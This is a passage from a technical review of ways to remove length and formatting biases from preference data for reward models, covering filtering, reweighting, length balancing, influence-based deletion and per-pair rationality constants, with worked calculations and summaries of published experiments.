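The average squared weight matters more than the largest weight. *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* (2012) illustrates why with two bell curves of equal width centered at 0 and 0.05. The curves are nearly identical, but the ratio between them, which gives the weights, grows without limit far out in the tail, where hardly any examples fall. The average squared weight is only 1.0025, so reweighting one curve to match the other would reduce the effective sample size by about a quarter of a percent.

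The bound is usually too loose to be useful for reward models built on large networks, because training selects a model using the data and a valid guarantee has to cover every model it could have selected. Weights may also have little effect on a network large enough to fit every pair, a problem that *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) and *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) both examine.

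### Easy pairs cost less to lose

Both retention formulas treat all pairs as equally informative, which they aren't. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, work out how much a Bradley-Terry pair contributes to the estimate of a reward model's final layer. Let $\Delta\phi$ be the difference between the two responses in the features that the final layer receives, and let $P$ be the predicted chance that the chosen response wins. The pair's Fisher information, a measure of how precisely the data determine the model's parameters, is

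$$P(1-P)\,\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^{\top}$$

The factor $P(1-P)$ is largest when $P$ = 0.5, where it equals 0.25. It falls to 0.09 (36% of the maximum) when $P$ = 0.9 and to 0.0099 (4%) when $P$ = 0.99. The same percentages appear in the table of retention rates because the algebra is the same, but $p$ there is a share of the dataset, while $P$ here is a prediction for one pair. Shen and colleagues compare an easy pair to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about how good either player is.

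Suppose filtering removes 2,000 pairs with $P$ = 0.9 and keeps 8,000 with $P$ = 0.6, and the feature differences are similar throughout. The removed pairs contribute 2,000 × 0.09 = 180 units of information and the others 8,000 × 0.24 = 1,920. The dataset loses 20% of its pairs but less than 9% of its information. A smaller loss of information than of pairs is plausible because a model that relies on length will assign a high $P$ to many of the majority pairs.

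The discount may be smaller in practice, for two reasons. When Singhal and colleagues tracked individual pairs through training, most margins stayed near zero, which puts $P$ near one half. Also, some pairs look easy only because the model is using length. They become harder and more informative once the length bonus is gone, so the biased model's predictions understate how much information the developer is discarding.

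$P(1-P)$ is not a good rule for choosing which labeled pairs to remove, because it is the same at $P$ = 0.1 as at $P$ = 0.9. A counterexample pair that the model confidently misranks therefore gets as low a value as a majority pair that it confidently gets right, although the misranked pair is the one a developer most needs to keep. Shen and colleagues use Fisher information, which includes this factor, to choose which pairs to send to annotators, before anyone knows the labels.

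### When less bias is worth fewer pairs

The usual way to weigh bias against variance is the mean squared error, which equals the squared bias plus the variance. Suppose a developer uses the pairs to estimate a win rate near one half, such as how often answers with a worked example beat answers without one, and length bias shifts the estimate by 0.05. With $n$ pairs the variance is about $0.25/n$. Removing 20% of the pairs raises it to $0.25/(0.8n)$. If the removal eliminates the bias, it pays off when

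$$\frac{0.25}{0.8\,n} < 0.05^2 + \frac{0.25}{n}$$

that is, when $n$ is above 25. The same calculation for other cases gives the following thresholds.

| Repair | Share retained | Pairs needed if the bias is 0.05 | Pairs needed if the bias is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting, $p$ = 0.6 | 96% | 4 | 104 |
| Filtering, $p$ = 0.6 | 80% | 25 | 625 |
| Weighting, $p$ = 0.9 | 36% | 178 | 4,444 |
| Filtering, $p$ = 0.9 | 20% | 400 | 10,000 |

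Preference datasets often contain tens of thousands of pairs, so variance hardly matters when the bias is several points. Little and Vartivarian observe the same about surveys, where bias comes to dominate the error because only variance shrinks as the sample grows.

All of this assumes that the repair corrects the bias by the right amount. If it turns a bias of +0.05 into one of −0.05, the squared bias stays the same and the variance goes up, so the repair increases the mean squared error at every sample size. In the running example, an even split overshoots by this much if the longer response deserved to win 55% of the time. Stopping at 55% would have been more accurate and would have removed only 1,111 pairs instead of 2,000.

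Variance matters mainly in rare subgroups. If only 20 pairs address a question, such as whether answers about drug doses should state a maximum, the standard error of a win rate is already 0.11, and a bias of 0.05 is hard to distinguish from noise. A subgroup can also lose a larger share of its pairs than the dataset as a whole. Filtering the running example removes a third of the majority pairs at random. If 200 pairs compare a full answer with a short refusal and the full answer wins 190 of them, this subgroup loses about 63 pairs, or 32%. Under balancing weights, its effective sample size is 198, but its total weight in training falls from 200 to 171.

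A win rate is a single number, whereas a network learns many separate distinctions, some from very few examples. If only two pairs in the dataset show that a certain medical claim is false, and the longer response won both, randomly removing a third of the majority pairs has about a one in nine chance of deleting both. Losing them would not noticeably change the mean squared error. The simple calculation is a fair guide to how well the data estimate broad tendencies, but it probably overstates what a network can still learn after filtering.

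### When there are no counterexamples

Both retention formulas go to zero as $p$ approaches 1. If the longer response wins every pair, filtering to an even split leaves an empty dataset, and reweighting has no pairs won by the shorter response to upweight. Both methods require overlap, which means that every kind of pair in the balanced target must also occur in the data. If a kind of pair has zero probability under the source distribution, computing its importance weight would require dividing by zero.

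Giving the majority pairs less weight doesn't solve this problem. Suppose that the longer response won all 300 pairs in which it was at least ten times as long as the other. On these pairs, the loss of a model that uses only length is $-300 \log \sigma(b)$, which keeps falling as the bonus $b$ grows. With a weight of 0.1 on each pair, the loss is $-30 \log \sigma(b)$, which also keeps falling. A smaller weight can leave the bonus smaller if training stops early, but no positive weight makes the loss favor a smaller bonus. The running example could easily include these 300 pairs, and its 4,000 counterexample pairs would still make the dataset look well supplied with counterexamples.

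A handful of counterexample pairs isn't much better than none. If a dataset of 10,000 pairs had only five, balancing would give each a weight of 1,000. The effective sample size would be 20, and a single wrong label would carry a tenth of the total weight. Counterexamples are also more likely to be mislabeled as $p$ rises. If the longer response were always better and annotators mislabeled 1% of the 10,000 pairs at random, $p$ would be 0.99 and all 100 counterexamples would be mistakes. Balancing would then give each mistake a weight of 50.

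Cortes and colleagues showed that importance weighting can work badly when the source data barely overlap the target, even if the weights are correct. They trained a simple classifier on points drawn from one pair of bell curves, weighted to match another pair. When the source curves were 0.75 times as wide as the target curves, the classifier learned quickly. When they were 0.3 times as wide, its error was still close to 50% after 5,000 training points, because few source points fell in the outer regions of the target and those few had weights large enough to determine the result.

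### Capping large weights

A common remedy is clipping, which replaces every weight above some cap by the cap itself. Clipping reduces the variance that a few heavy pairs cause, but some of the original bias remains. In a dataset of 10,000 pairs with $p$ = 0.99, balancing gives each of the 100 counterexample pairs a weight of 50, and lower caps have these effects:

| Cap on the weights | Effective sample size | Longer response's share of the total weight | Length bonus learned by a length-only model |
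|---|---|---|---|
| None | 396 | 50% | 0 |
| 25 | 865 | 67% | 0.69 |
| 10 | 2,874 | 83% | 1.61 |
| 5 | 6,020 | 91% | 2.30 |
| All weights equal | 10,000 | 99% | 4.60 |

Clipping weights at 25 increases the effective sample size, but it makes an estimate less accurate if that estimate reflects the full surplus of wins by longer responses. The variance of a win rate falls from 0.0006 to 0.0003, but clipping introduces a squared bias of 0.028. For such an estimate, clipping at 25 would reduce the mean squared error only in a dataset of about 120 pairs or fewer, which would contain a single counterexample. For judgments that have little to do with length, the bias is much smaller and clipping may well help.

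In the bell-curve experiment, clipping made no difference until Cortes and colleagues capped the largest 1% of the weights, which made the classifier worse. The weights in that experiment were exactly right, and they expect clipping to be more useful when large weights come from estimation error. This can happen when a developer fits a model to predict how often a response of a given length wins. If the model predicts a chance of 0.001 when the true chance is 0.01, the weight will be 500 instead of 50.

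Another method in the same work groups examples with similar weights and gives each example the average weight of its group. A single group makes all the weights equal, and one example per group leaves them unchanged, so the number of groups sets the balance between bias and variance. Cortes and colleagues chose that number by cross-validation, which tests each setting on data held out from training, and the classifier learned faster than with the exact weights.

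## Removing biased pairs

The retention formulas give the number of pairs that filtering removes but not which ones. That choice matters, because a pair won by the longer response may be a labelling error or the only pair in the dataset that shows a certain claim to be false. Developers mostly choose by one of four rules. They delete every pair that contains the feature, subsample until wins and losses are symmetric, delete pairs according to a model's confidence, or delete pairs that seem to harm performance on a trusted validation set. (Some also drop judgments that change with the order of presentation, which addresses only position bias.)

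### What each rule discards

Deleting every pair with the feature suits features that are either present or absent, such as bold type. This removes both the mixed pairs, in which only one response has the feature, and the pairs in which both do. In the analysis in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), where the feature is agreement with the user, only mixed pairs can shift the reward of agreeing responses relative to correcting ones, given unlimited data and no constraint on the scores. If that holds roughly for real models, deleting the pairs in which both responses use bold type does not reduce the bias and discards information about quality. Deleting the mixed pairs removes the biased labels, but it also removes the counterexample pairs. The data then contain no evidence that bold type is irrelevant, and the reward model keeps whatever preference it had from earlier training.

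Subsampling to symmetry removes only the surplus of pairs favoring one side, so pairs favoring each side remain. It can remove far less data than deleting every pair with the biased feature. In the version of UltraFeedback that Zhang and colleagues tabulated, 34.5% of chosen responses and 27.9% of rejected ones contained a list. Lists would become equally common in both after removing 6.6% of the dataset, the surplus of pairs in which only the chosen response had a list. Deleting every pair with a list would remove about 53% of the dataset if lists occurred independently in the two responses. The weakness of subsampling, as in the running example, is that most of the pairs it removes may have correct labels.

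A developer can apply the confidence rule without defining the feature. The developer trains a first reward model, records its margin on every training pair, and removes the pairs whose margins fall in some range. But a large margin can mean either that the longer response won or that the rejected response was plainly wrong, so the rule removes pairs that clearly show a difference in quality along with the biased ones.

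Influence-based deletion starts from a small validation set that the developer trusts. An influence function estimates how much each training pair raises or lowers the loss on that set, and the developer removes the pairs that raise it most. If the validation set is itself biased, this method also removes correctly labeled pairs that conflict with it.

### Balancing length in bins of ten tokens

In their 2023 study, Singhal and colleagues balanced WebGPT, Stack and RLCD by length:

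1. For each pair, subtract the length of the rejected response from that of the chosen one, in tokens.
2. Sort the differences into bins ten tokens wide.
3. Match each bin with its mirror image, so that pairs whose chosen response was 20 tokens longer go with pairs whose chosen response was 20 tokens shorter.
4. Subsample the larger bin of each match down to the size of the smaller.
5. Train a new reward model on the remaining pairs.

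This is stricter than making longer and shorter responses win equally often. Suppose the running example splits as follows, with three wide bins for brevity:

| Gap in length | Longer won | Shorter won | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2,400 | 2,600 | 4,800 |
| Medium | 2,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Large | 1,600 | 400 | 800 |
| All pairs | 6,000 | 4,000 | 7,600 |

An even split between pairs won by the longer response and pairs won by the shorter one would keep 8,000 pairs overall. But the length gap would still tend to be wider in the pairs the longer response won, so chosen responses would remain longer on average. Splitting the pairs evenly within each length-gap bin eliminates that average difference, but it removes 400 more pairs and reduces the share of pairs with a large gap from 20% of the data to 11%. Any bin in which the shorter response never won would be dropped.

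In the same study, Singhal and colleagues also filtered pairs by confidence, to test whether a set of easy pairs teaches the model to rely on length. They averaged each pair's margin over several passes through the data, kept about half of the pairs, and reported results for a model trained on the low-confidence ones.

| Training data | WebGPT: accuracy, correlation with length | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
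| All pairs | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70%, 0.55 | 80%, 0.67 |
| Balanced by length | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| Low-confidence pairs only | 58.8%, 0.67 | 59.5%, 0.31 | 77.2%, 0.57 |

On WebGPT, balancing removed the model's preference for length and nearly everything else it had learned. Its accuracy was 52.6% on about 1,600 test pairs, which is barely distinguishable from guessing given a standard error of 1.25 points. The balanced model did better on Stack because it could still use signals other than length. On RLCD, balancing hardly changed the correlation with length, possibly because the rejected responses came from prompts asking for unhelpful output, so the model could learn other features of helpful text that correlate with length.

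Deleting pairs by confidence worked less well than its rationale suggests. It reduced accuracy on Stack as much as balancing did, or slightly more, and left most of the correlation with length on the other two datasets. When Singhal and colleagues removed the easiest pairs from RLCD, the margins on the remaining pairs clustered more tightly around zero, as they already did on WebGPT, where length dominated most. The model seems to have also learned something besides length from the easy pairs.

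Adding data worked better than removing it in this study. Singhal and colleagues enlarged each dataset by 25% with pairs in which one response answers the prompt and the other answers a different prompt. The correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.43 on all three datasets, and accuracy stayed the same or rose.

### How much of the lost accuracy was real

If the test pairs share the training pairs' tilt toward length, as they presumably do, a model loses points by ceasing to use length. The size of this effect follows from two numbers. Let $a$ be the share of pairs that a model ranks correctly when the longer response won, and $b$ the share when the shorter one won. If longer responses won a share $p$ of the test pairs, the model's accuracy exceeds what it would score on an evenly split test by

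$$p\,a + (1-p)\,b - \frac{a+b}{2} = \left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)(a-b)$$

Bu and colleagues reran the balancing on WebGPT with a newer base model. Their error rates give $a$ = 80.6% and $b$ = 35.8% for the ordinary model, and $a$ = 55.7% and $b$ = 62.8% for the balanced one. The balanced model scored 3.2 points lower on the actual test set, but on an evenly split test it would score one point higher (59.2% against 58.2%). That gain is too small to rely on, because the published figures don't fit a single test split exactly (the ordinary model's rates imply that the shorter response won 41% of the pairs, the balanced model's 47%). Still, the figures don't suggest that balancing made this model worse at recognising quality.

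The tilt of the test set would explain only part of the 2023 losses. With $p$ = 0.557 and the same values of $a$ and $b$, it would explain about 3 of the 8.9 points lost on WebGPT, or about 5 if the ordinary model had been right every time the longer response won and the balanced model had favored neither longer nor shorter responses. On RLCD, the balanced model still followed length almost as closely as before balancing, so a biased test set can account for little of the 6.9 points lost.

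The most obvious explanation for the rest of the drop in accuracy is that fewer pairs remain. By the retention formula, an even split keeps at most 89% of WebGPT, 81% of Stack and 74% of RLCD, and matching by bins keeps less. Singhal and colleagues don't report how many pairs they removed, and they trained no model on a random subset of the same size. Without that control, we can't tell whether accuracy fell because the dataset shrank or because of which pairs they removed. Losing 11% of WebGPT's pairs, or somewhat more, seems too little to take a model from 61.5% accuracy to near chance, so an unlucky training run may have contributed.

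The loss of accuracy from balancing also varies with the model and the test. In the rerun by Bu and colleagues, accuracy fell from 64.5% to 61.0% for Llama-3-8B and from 63.3% to 57.6% for Vicuna-13B. When they tested the smaller Vicuna model on dialogues from a different source, balancing cut the correlation with length from 0.66 to 0.32, and accuracy stayed at 63%. On Stack's technical questions, accuracy fell from 60.7% to 54.2%.

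### Policies trained on the filtered rewards

Singhal and colleagues also used PPO to train policies against their reward models. Simulated annotators, built on OpenAI's language models, then compared each policy's answers with those of the policy trained on the ordinary reward. Each cell shows the policy's mean answer length in tokens and its win rate.

| Reward model | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
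| None (before PPO) | 100, 42% | 203, 42% | 59, 37% |
| Trained on all pairs | 230, 50% | 257, 50% | 94, 50% |
| Balanced by length | not reported | 148, 57% | 82, 44% |
| Low-confidence pairs only | 141, 44% | 244, 44% | 97, 50% |

Balancing succeeded on Stack. It lowered the reward model's accuracy by 8 points, but the policy trained on that reward wrote much shorter answers and won 57% of comparisons. The low-confidence reward model had nearly the same accuracy as the balanced one, yet its policy won only 44%, so accuracy on held-out pairs was evidently a poor guide to which reward would train the better policy. However, the policy trained on the ordinary reward averaged 257 tokens against a generation limit of 256, so many of its answers were probably cut off. The balanced policy may have won some comparisons only because its answers were complete.

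In the WebGPT rerun by Bu and colleagues, the balanced policy lost to the ordinary one mostly on prompts where the longer response had won in the data. It won 20% of comparisons on those prompts and lost 56%. The two policies were close on the other prompts, where the balanced policy won 30% and lost 34%.

### Deleting every pair with bold text or lists

Deletion is harder to use against format bias because lists are so common. Zhang and colleagues built a preference dataset from UltraFeedback, using pairs whose grades differed by more than one point, and deleted every pair in which either response contained bold text or a list. That removed 57% of the data. They measured format bias with their 200 test pairs per pattern, and general ability with RewardBench, a benchmark of labelled pairs in four categories. Before scoring, they removed the RewardBench pairs in which only one response had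 the format, so a model can't gain on the remaining pairs by favouring whichever response has a list. This makes the comparison cleaner than the one on WebGPT.

| Reward model | Prefers bold | Prefers list | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 89.0% | 92.5% | 98.3 | 71.4 | 83.1 | 85.1 |
| Pairs with bold or lists deleted | 49.0% | 52.5% | 92.2 | 64.4 | 75.5 | 81.4 |
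| All pairs, two-part reward | 50.5% | 53.0% | 97.2 | 72.8 | 82.9 | 89.7 |

Deletion did what it was supposed to do about format, and cost between 4 and 8 points in every category. The two-part reward removed about as much of the bias and kept the ability. Like the model that Bu and colleagues built for length, it has a quality score $r_q$ and a second score, here $r_f$ for format, which add up to the total during training. With $m_q$ and $m_f$ for the two parts of the margin and $n$ for the number of bold words or list items in a response, the loss is roughly

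$$-\log \sigma(m_q + m_f) + \lambda\,\big(|\rho(r_q, n)| - \rho(r_f, n)\big)$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation within a batch of training examples and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. The second term works as it does for length, but after training the developer throws $r_f$ away instead of letting the prompt decide how much of it to add back. (Zhang and colleagues write that they kept the format score for evaluation, which must be a slip, since their loss ties that score to the format.)

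The two-part reward keeps all the data, but it can fail in ways that deletion doesn't. In many preference datasets, fewer than 2% of responses contain bold type, so most batches have hardly any, and the correlation becomes unstable. In the first version, correcting for bold type alone cut the Chat score to 84.2, well below the score with deletion. Zhang and colleagues then grouped the pairs that contained the pattern and skipped the correlation term for batches without it, which brought the Chat score back to 98.0.

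### The number of pairs or the kind

Zhang and colleagues blame the lower scores on the smaller dataset. They did not test this explanation by deleting a random 57% of the data for comparison, and there is some evidence against it.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, ran a random control on UltraFeedback, though for another purpose. Their data consist of separate judgments on aspects of a response, such as honesty or helpfulness, and these judgments sometimes conflict. They trained a small reward model on each aspect and kept the 30% of pairs on which the other aspects' models most agreed with the label. They then tuned Llama-3.1-8B with DPO and compared its answers with GPT-4's.

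| Pairs used for DPO | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| All | 15.2% | 21.1% |
| Random 30% | 14.7% | 19.6% |
| Selected 30% | 21.0% | 26.1% |

Removing 70% of the pairs at random lowered the policy's win rate by half a point, or by 1.6 points after adjusting for length. If reward models are similarly insensitive to the size of UltraFeedback, losing 57% of it would not explain drops of 4 to 8 points, and the kind of pair removed would have to matter. That is plausible, because answers with lists are presumably concentrated in certain tasks, such as giving instructions or comparing options. But a reward model's accuracy could depend more on sample size than a policy's win rate does. Settling the question would require the missing control, a reward model trained after removing 57% of the pairs at random.

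The same experiment gives the clearest evidence that filtering can help. Training on the selected pairs scored more than 6 points higher than training on an equal number of random pairs. However, this filter targets conflicting labels, and the models that select the pairs can introduce a spurious feature. If they all favour long answers, they will agree on pairs in which the longer answer won. Zhang, Liu and colleagues found that selection worked less well without a correction for length.

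Part of that correction was a partial form of balancing. They divided the pairs into those with a longer chosen response, a share $f_+$, and the rest, a share $f_-$, and sampled the first group with probability

$$\frac{e^{f_+/\tau}}{e^{f_+/\tau} + e^{f_-/\tau}}$$

where the temperature $\tau$ controls how far the sample moves toward an even split. In the running example, with shares of 0.6 and 0.4, a temperature of 1 gives a split of 55 to 45. A developer who believes that longer responses deserve some of their surplus can stop there instead of going to 50.

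### How little it takes to bring the bias back

Besides adding a few one-sided pairs to data without lists, Zhang and colleagues tested bold type and other amounts of added pairs. In each case, they first removed from UltraFeedback every pair containing the pattern. The table shows the reward model's preference for the pattern on the 200 test pairs.

| Biased pairs added, as a share of the data | Prefers bold | Prefers list |
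|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not reported | 79.5% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude from the first row that deletion does not fully remove a preference for bold type. That would make sense if the preference came from the base model's earlier training, which deleting pairs doesn't change. But the evidence is weak. With 200 pairs, the standard error is about 3.5 points, so 57.5% is only about two standard errors above an even split. The model in their RewardBench comparison also came out at 49.0% after what looks like the same kind of deletion.

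The rest of the table is more worrying for anyone who relies on deletion, because deletion leaves no counterexamples to offset even a few hundred one-sided pairs. Suppose a developer instead subsampled UltraFeedback until lists won and lost equally often. If lists occur independently, this would leave roughly 11,200 mixed pairs on each side. Adding 430 biased pairs, or 0.7% of the original data, would then lead a model whose only input is whether a response contains a list to give lists a bonus of log(11,630/11,200) = 0.04. Adding the same 430 pairs after complete deletion would favour an ever larger bonus.

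An imperfect detector causes a milder version of the problem. If the program that searches for lists misses a random 1% of the mixed pairs, the remaining pairs favor lists as strongly as the full set did. A list-only model trained to convergence on them would learn the original bonus. In practice, training stops earlier and the bonus stays smaller, but removing 99% of the biased pairs may still reduce the bias by less than 99%.

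Zhang and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-it write five responses to each of 59,000 prompts, ranked them with a reward model, and ran DPO on the best and worst. The trained policies used more bold type and lists with all four reward models, including the one trained only on data from which both had been deleted. The bias may have survived the deletion, or good answers may simply contain more lists, and this experiment doesn't distinguish the two explanations.

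Methods that keep generating new responses during training exploited the bias further. Starting from a version of Llama-3-8B that used bold type in 0.4% of its answers and lists in 27%, Zhang and colleagues trained on a reward model with both biases added:

| Training method | Answers with bold type | Answers with lists |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, one round | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% |
| DPO, repeated with new responses | 26.9% | 55.6% |

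Selecting the best of many responses, without further training, had a smaller effect. As the number of candidates rose from 1 to 256, the share of selected responses with bold type rose from 42.8% to 51.9% in a model that already used it heavily. Zhang and colleagues used the two-part reward to re-rank existing models but did not train a policy on it, so it remains unclear whether its format bias would stay low during such training.

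### Deleting by influence

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, tested whether influence can find biased labels. The influence of pair $i$ on the validation loss is

$$-\nabla L_{\text{val}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i$$

Here $\nabla \ell_i$ is the gradient of the pair's loss, the direction in which the model's parameters would move to increase that loss. $\nabla L_{\text{val}}$ is the gradient of the validation loss, and $H$ describes how the training loss curves around the trained model. A positive value means that giving the pair more weight would increase the validation loss. Computing $H$ exactly is infeasible for a large model, so Min and colleagues approximated it and compressed each gradient from 42 million numbers to 65,000. Preparing 100,000 pairs took 11 hours, and computing the influence scores then took a minute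 and a half.

The experiment used 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data, with errors planted by changing 6.56% of the labels so that the longer response won. The validation set was 2,629 pairs in which a short, helpful response had won. A planted error had a higher influence score than an untouched pair 80% of the time. With scores based on the reward model's confidence, the figure was 62%, which is further evidence against the confidence rule. For labels changed to favour flattery or agreement with the user, the figures were 71% with influence scores and 59% with confidence scores.

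A filter with an 80% chance of ranking two pairs correctly would still have to falsely flag 33.6% of the untouched pairs to catch four-fifths of the planted errors. In this dataset, a developer would delete about 5,500 pairs, or 37% of the data, to remove 787 planted errors. Deleting the same number of pairs at random would remove about 360.

The scores are more useful for the pairs ranked most harmful. Min and colleagues also ran the method on the original labels, without planted errors, and had people check the 100 top-ranked pairs. The checkers found 47 wrong labels, 38 correct ones and 15 ties, compared with 13 wrong labels in 100 random pairs. Deleting only these top-ranked pairs would therefore remove more errors than correct labels, which random subsampling for length can't do unless errors are very common.

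Min and colleagues reversed the labels of the pairs they flagged, rather than deleting the pairs, and trained again. Reversing as many labels as they had planted raised accuracy on short-answer validation pairs from 49.9% to 59.4%, slightly above the 58.5% of a model trained on the untouched data. Deletion would probably achieve less, because removing a pair only takes away a push of size σ(−m) on the margin m, while reversing its label also adds a push of size σ(m) the other way, for a total of 1. Deletion therefore has half the effect of reversal at a margin of 0 and 12% of the effect at a margin of 2.

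The validation set determines what counts as an error. When Min and colleagues replaced the short-answer set with pairs in which the long answer won, the score ranked planted errors below untouched pairs about 80% of the time. Detection fell to 62% when the short answers came from a different dataset. The number of validation pairs mattered much less, and 50 were enough.

A validation set in which the shorter answer always wins also can't be used to distinguish padded answers from long answers that deserved to win. When Min and colleagues reversed 1.5 labels for every error they had planted, accuracy on pairs won by the shorter answer rose to 64.1%, well above the result with the untouched data. On pairs won by the longer answer, it fell to 38.1%, compared with 41.8% with the untouched data. They suggest that the method had found biased labels already in the original dataset, but the same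 results would be expected if the model had begun to penalise length. A validation set with both kinds of pair would be safer, though in their tests using one caught fewer of the planted errors.

### Curation at scale

The reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 was trained on 26 million pairs selected from a pool of 40 million. This selection left out 35% of the pool but kept more than 400 times as many pairs as the common version of UltraFeedback contains. A high benchmark score alone can't show that filtering improved such a model, because its training data also differ from those of other models in size, sources and labels. The fair comparison is with a model trained on 26 million random pairs from the same pool. Comparing it with a model trained on all 40 million would show whether removing pairs had helped at all.

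Even after heavy curation, a later correction can do harm. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model against an 8-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2 and subtracted a penalty for each token. The answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident in tone and less accurate on open questions. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels. When longer answers no longer raised the reward, the policy apparently learned to raise it another way.

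That experiment penalised the reward and left the data unchanged, so it applies to filtering only by analogy. The analogy is close because the preferred responses in a dataset balanced by length can still be the more confident ones. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set of test responses can show whether a bias has been removed or has moved to another feature, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every response. None of the 30 published repairs they surveyed included the evidence needed to tell which had happened. They recommend optimising against the repaired reward from at least two starting policies and measuring how length, confidence and sycophancy change.

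Zhang and colleagues examined a public reward model, FsfairX-Llama-3-8B, that other researchers had retrained on data designed to remove several biases, though not those toward formatting. After retraining, its preference for bold type fell from 95.5% to 77.5%, but its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%.

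## Reweighting pairs

Reweighting can keep or delete a pair, as filtering does, but it can also halve or double the pair's influence. The developer can base each pair's weight on how often responses with a named feature win in the data, a score for how biased the label looks, or a measurement of how the pair affects a benchmark.

### Weights from a named feature

The balancing weights of 0.83 and 1.25 in the running example come from the frequencies of longer and shorter winners. They treat every win by the longer response alike, whether it was longer by one word or by 500. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MWPO*, make the weight depend on the gap instead. They multiply the DPO loss of each pair by

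$$w = \sigma\big(\lambda\,(|y^-| - |y^+|)\big)$$

where $|y|$ is the length of a response in tokens and $\lambda$ sets the strength. Two responses of equal length give a weight of 0.5. The weight falls towards 0 as the chosen response gets longer than the rejected one, and rises towards 1 as it gets shorter.

Suppose the two lengths differ by the same amount $g$ in every pair of the running example. The weights then change a length-only model's bonus from log(6000/4000), or about 0.405, to log(6000/4000) − λg. With λg = 0.405, the 6,000 pairs get a weight of 0.4 and the 4,000 pairs get 0.6, so each group has a total weight of 2,400 and the bonus is zero. With λg = 1, the bonus becomes a penalty of 0.6. The formula doesn't depend on how often longer responses win, so a developer has to tune λ for each dataset or risk overshooting.

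Xu and colleagues combine this weight with a second one, σ(m), which favors pairs that the policy already ranks correctly. They argue that a pair the policy confidently misranks may be mislabeled. But a length-biased policy will also misrank many counterexample pairs. At a margin of −2, the gradient of the DPO loss with respect to the margin has a magnitude of 0.88. An equal mixture of the two weights includes the square root of σ(m) as a factor, which reduces that magnitude to 0.30 and so works against the length weight.

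Trained with both weights, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model won 23.8% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's answers with GPT-4's and adjusts the win rate for length. That is 8.7 points more than with ordinary DPO, and average answer length fell by 9.4%. It is unclear from these figures how much the length weight contributed on its own.

### A constant inside the loss

An ordinary weight $w$ multiplies the whole loss of a pair, giving $-w \log \sigma(m)$. A developer can instead put a constant $c$, called the rationality parameter, inside the logistic function, giving $-\log \sigma(c\,m)$. A very large $c$ describes an annotator who always picks the response with the higher score, and $c = 0$ describes one who picks at random. Giving a pair a low $c$ therefore means assuming that its label is noisy.

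The two methods have the same effect on a pair with a margin of zero but differ at other margins. The table shows the size of the loss's gradient with respect to the margin.

| Margin | Ordinary loss | Weight of 0.1 outside | Constant of 0.1 inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.098 | 0.060 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.0018 | 0.040 |

The inner constant produces a smaller gradient than the outer weight on a pair that the model misranks, but a gradient 22 times as large on a pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin.

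A low constant on every pair makes a length bias worse. In the running example, a constant of 0.5 on every pair doubles the length bonus from 0.405 to 0.81, because a 60% win rate implies a larger score difference when the labels are noisier. An outer weight of 0.5 on every pair leaves the bonus at 0.405. Removing the bonus requires different constants for the two groups. Constants of 2/3 for majority pairs and 1 for counterexample pairs bring it to zero, the same ratio as for balancing weights. Setting the majority constant too low reverses the bias, and does so more strongly than an outer weight of the same size. At 0.1 for majority pairs, the bonus becomes −2.39 with an inner constant and −1.90 with an outer weight.

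Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, set the constant separately for each pair. They studied errors of reasoning instead of length. One example is the conjunction fallacy, in which people who read about an outspoken philosophy graduate judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller at all. Their procedure for the larger of two datasets, CogBias, had five steps:

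1. Take a question with a correct answer and an answer typical of a known bias. The dataset has about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases.
2. Build four preference pairs from it, three with the biased answer marked as chosen and one with the correct answer.
3. Have a judge model compare the two answers in both orders, and turn its verdicts into a probability $D$ that the chosen answer reflects a bias.
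4. Set the constant to $c = \sigma(30\,(0.4 - D))$.
5. Train a reward model with these constants, and use it to train a policy by reinforcement learning.

The constant is 0.998 when $D$ is 0.2 and 0.002 when $D$ is 0.6, so the method almost deletes the pairs whose labels look biased.

The resulting policy answered 67.6% of 2,900 test questions correctly, compared with 42.4% before any tuning. Policies trained with a fixed constant of 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1, or with random constants, scored about 1.7%. No fixed constant could have worked, because when three labels favor the biased answer for every one that favors the correct answer, the fitted margin favors the biased answer by $\log(3)/c$, which is positive for every constant $c$. The correct answer wins only if the constant for its labels is more than three times the constant for the biased labels. With five biased labels for each correct one,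 it has to be more than five times as large, and accuracy dropped to 53.5%.

A test on the smaller dataset, BRU, supports the same conclusion. When Horter and colleagues let the constant depend only on how likely the question was to provoke a bias, accuracy was 9.4%, about the same as with a fixed constant of 1. All the pairs for a question then share one constant, so it can't change which answer wins. Accuracy was 54.6% when the constant depended on the chosen answer. The test set had only 21 questions, but a gap that wide is hard to attribute to chance.

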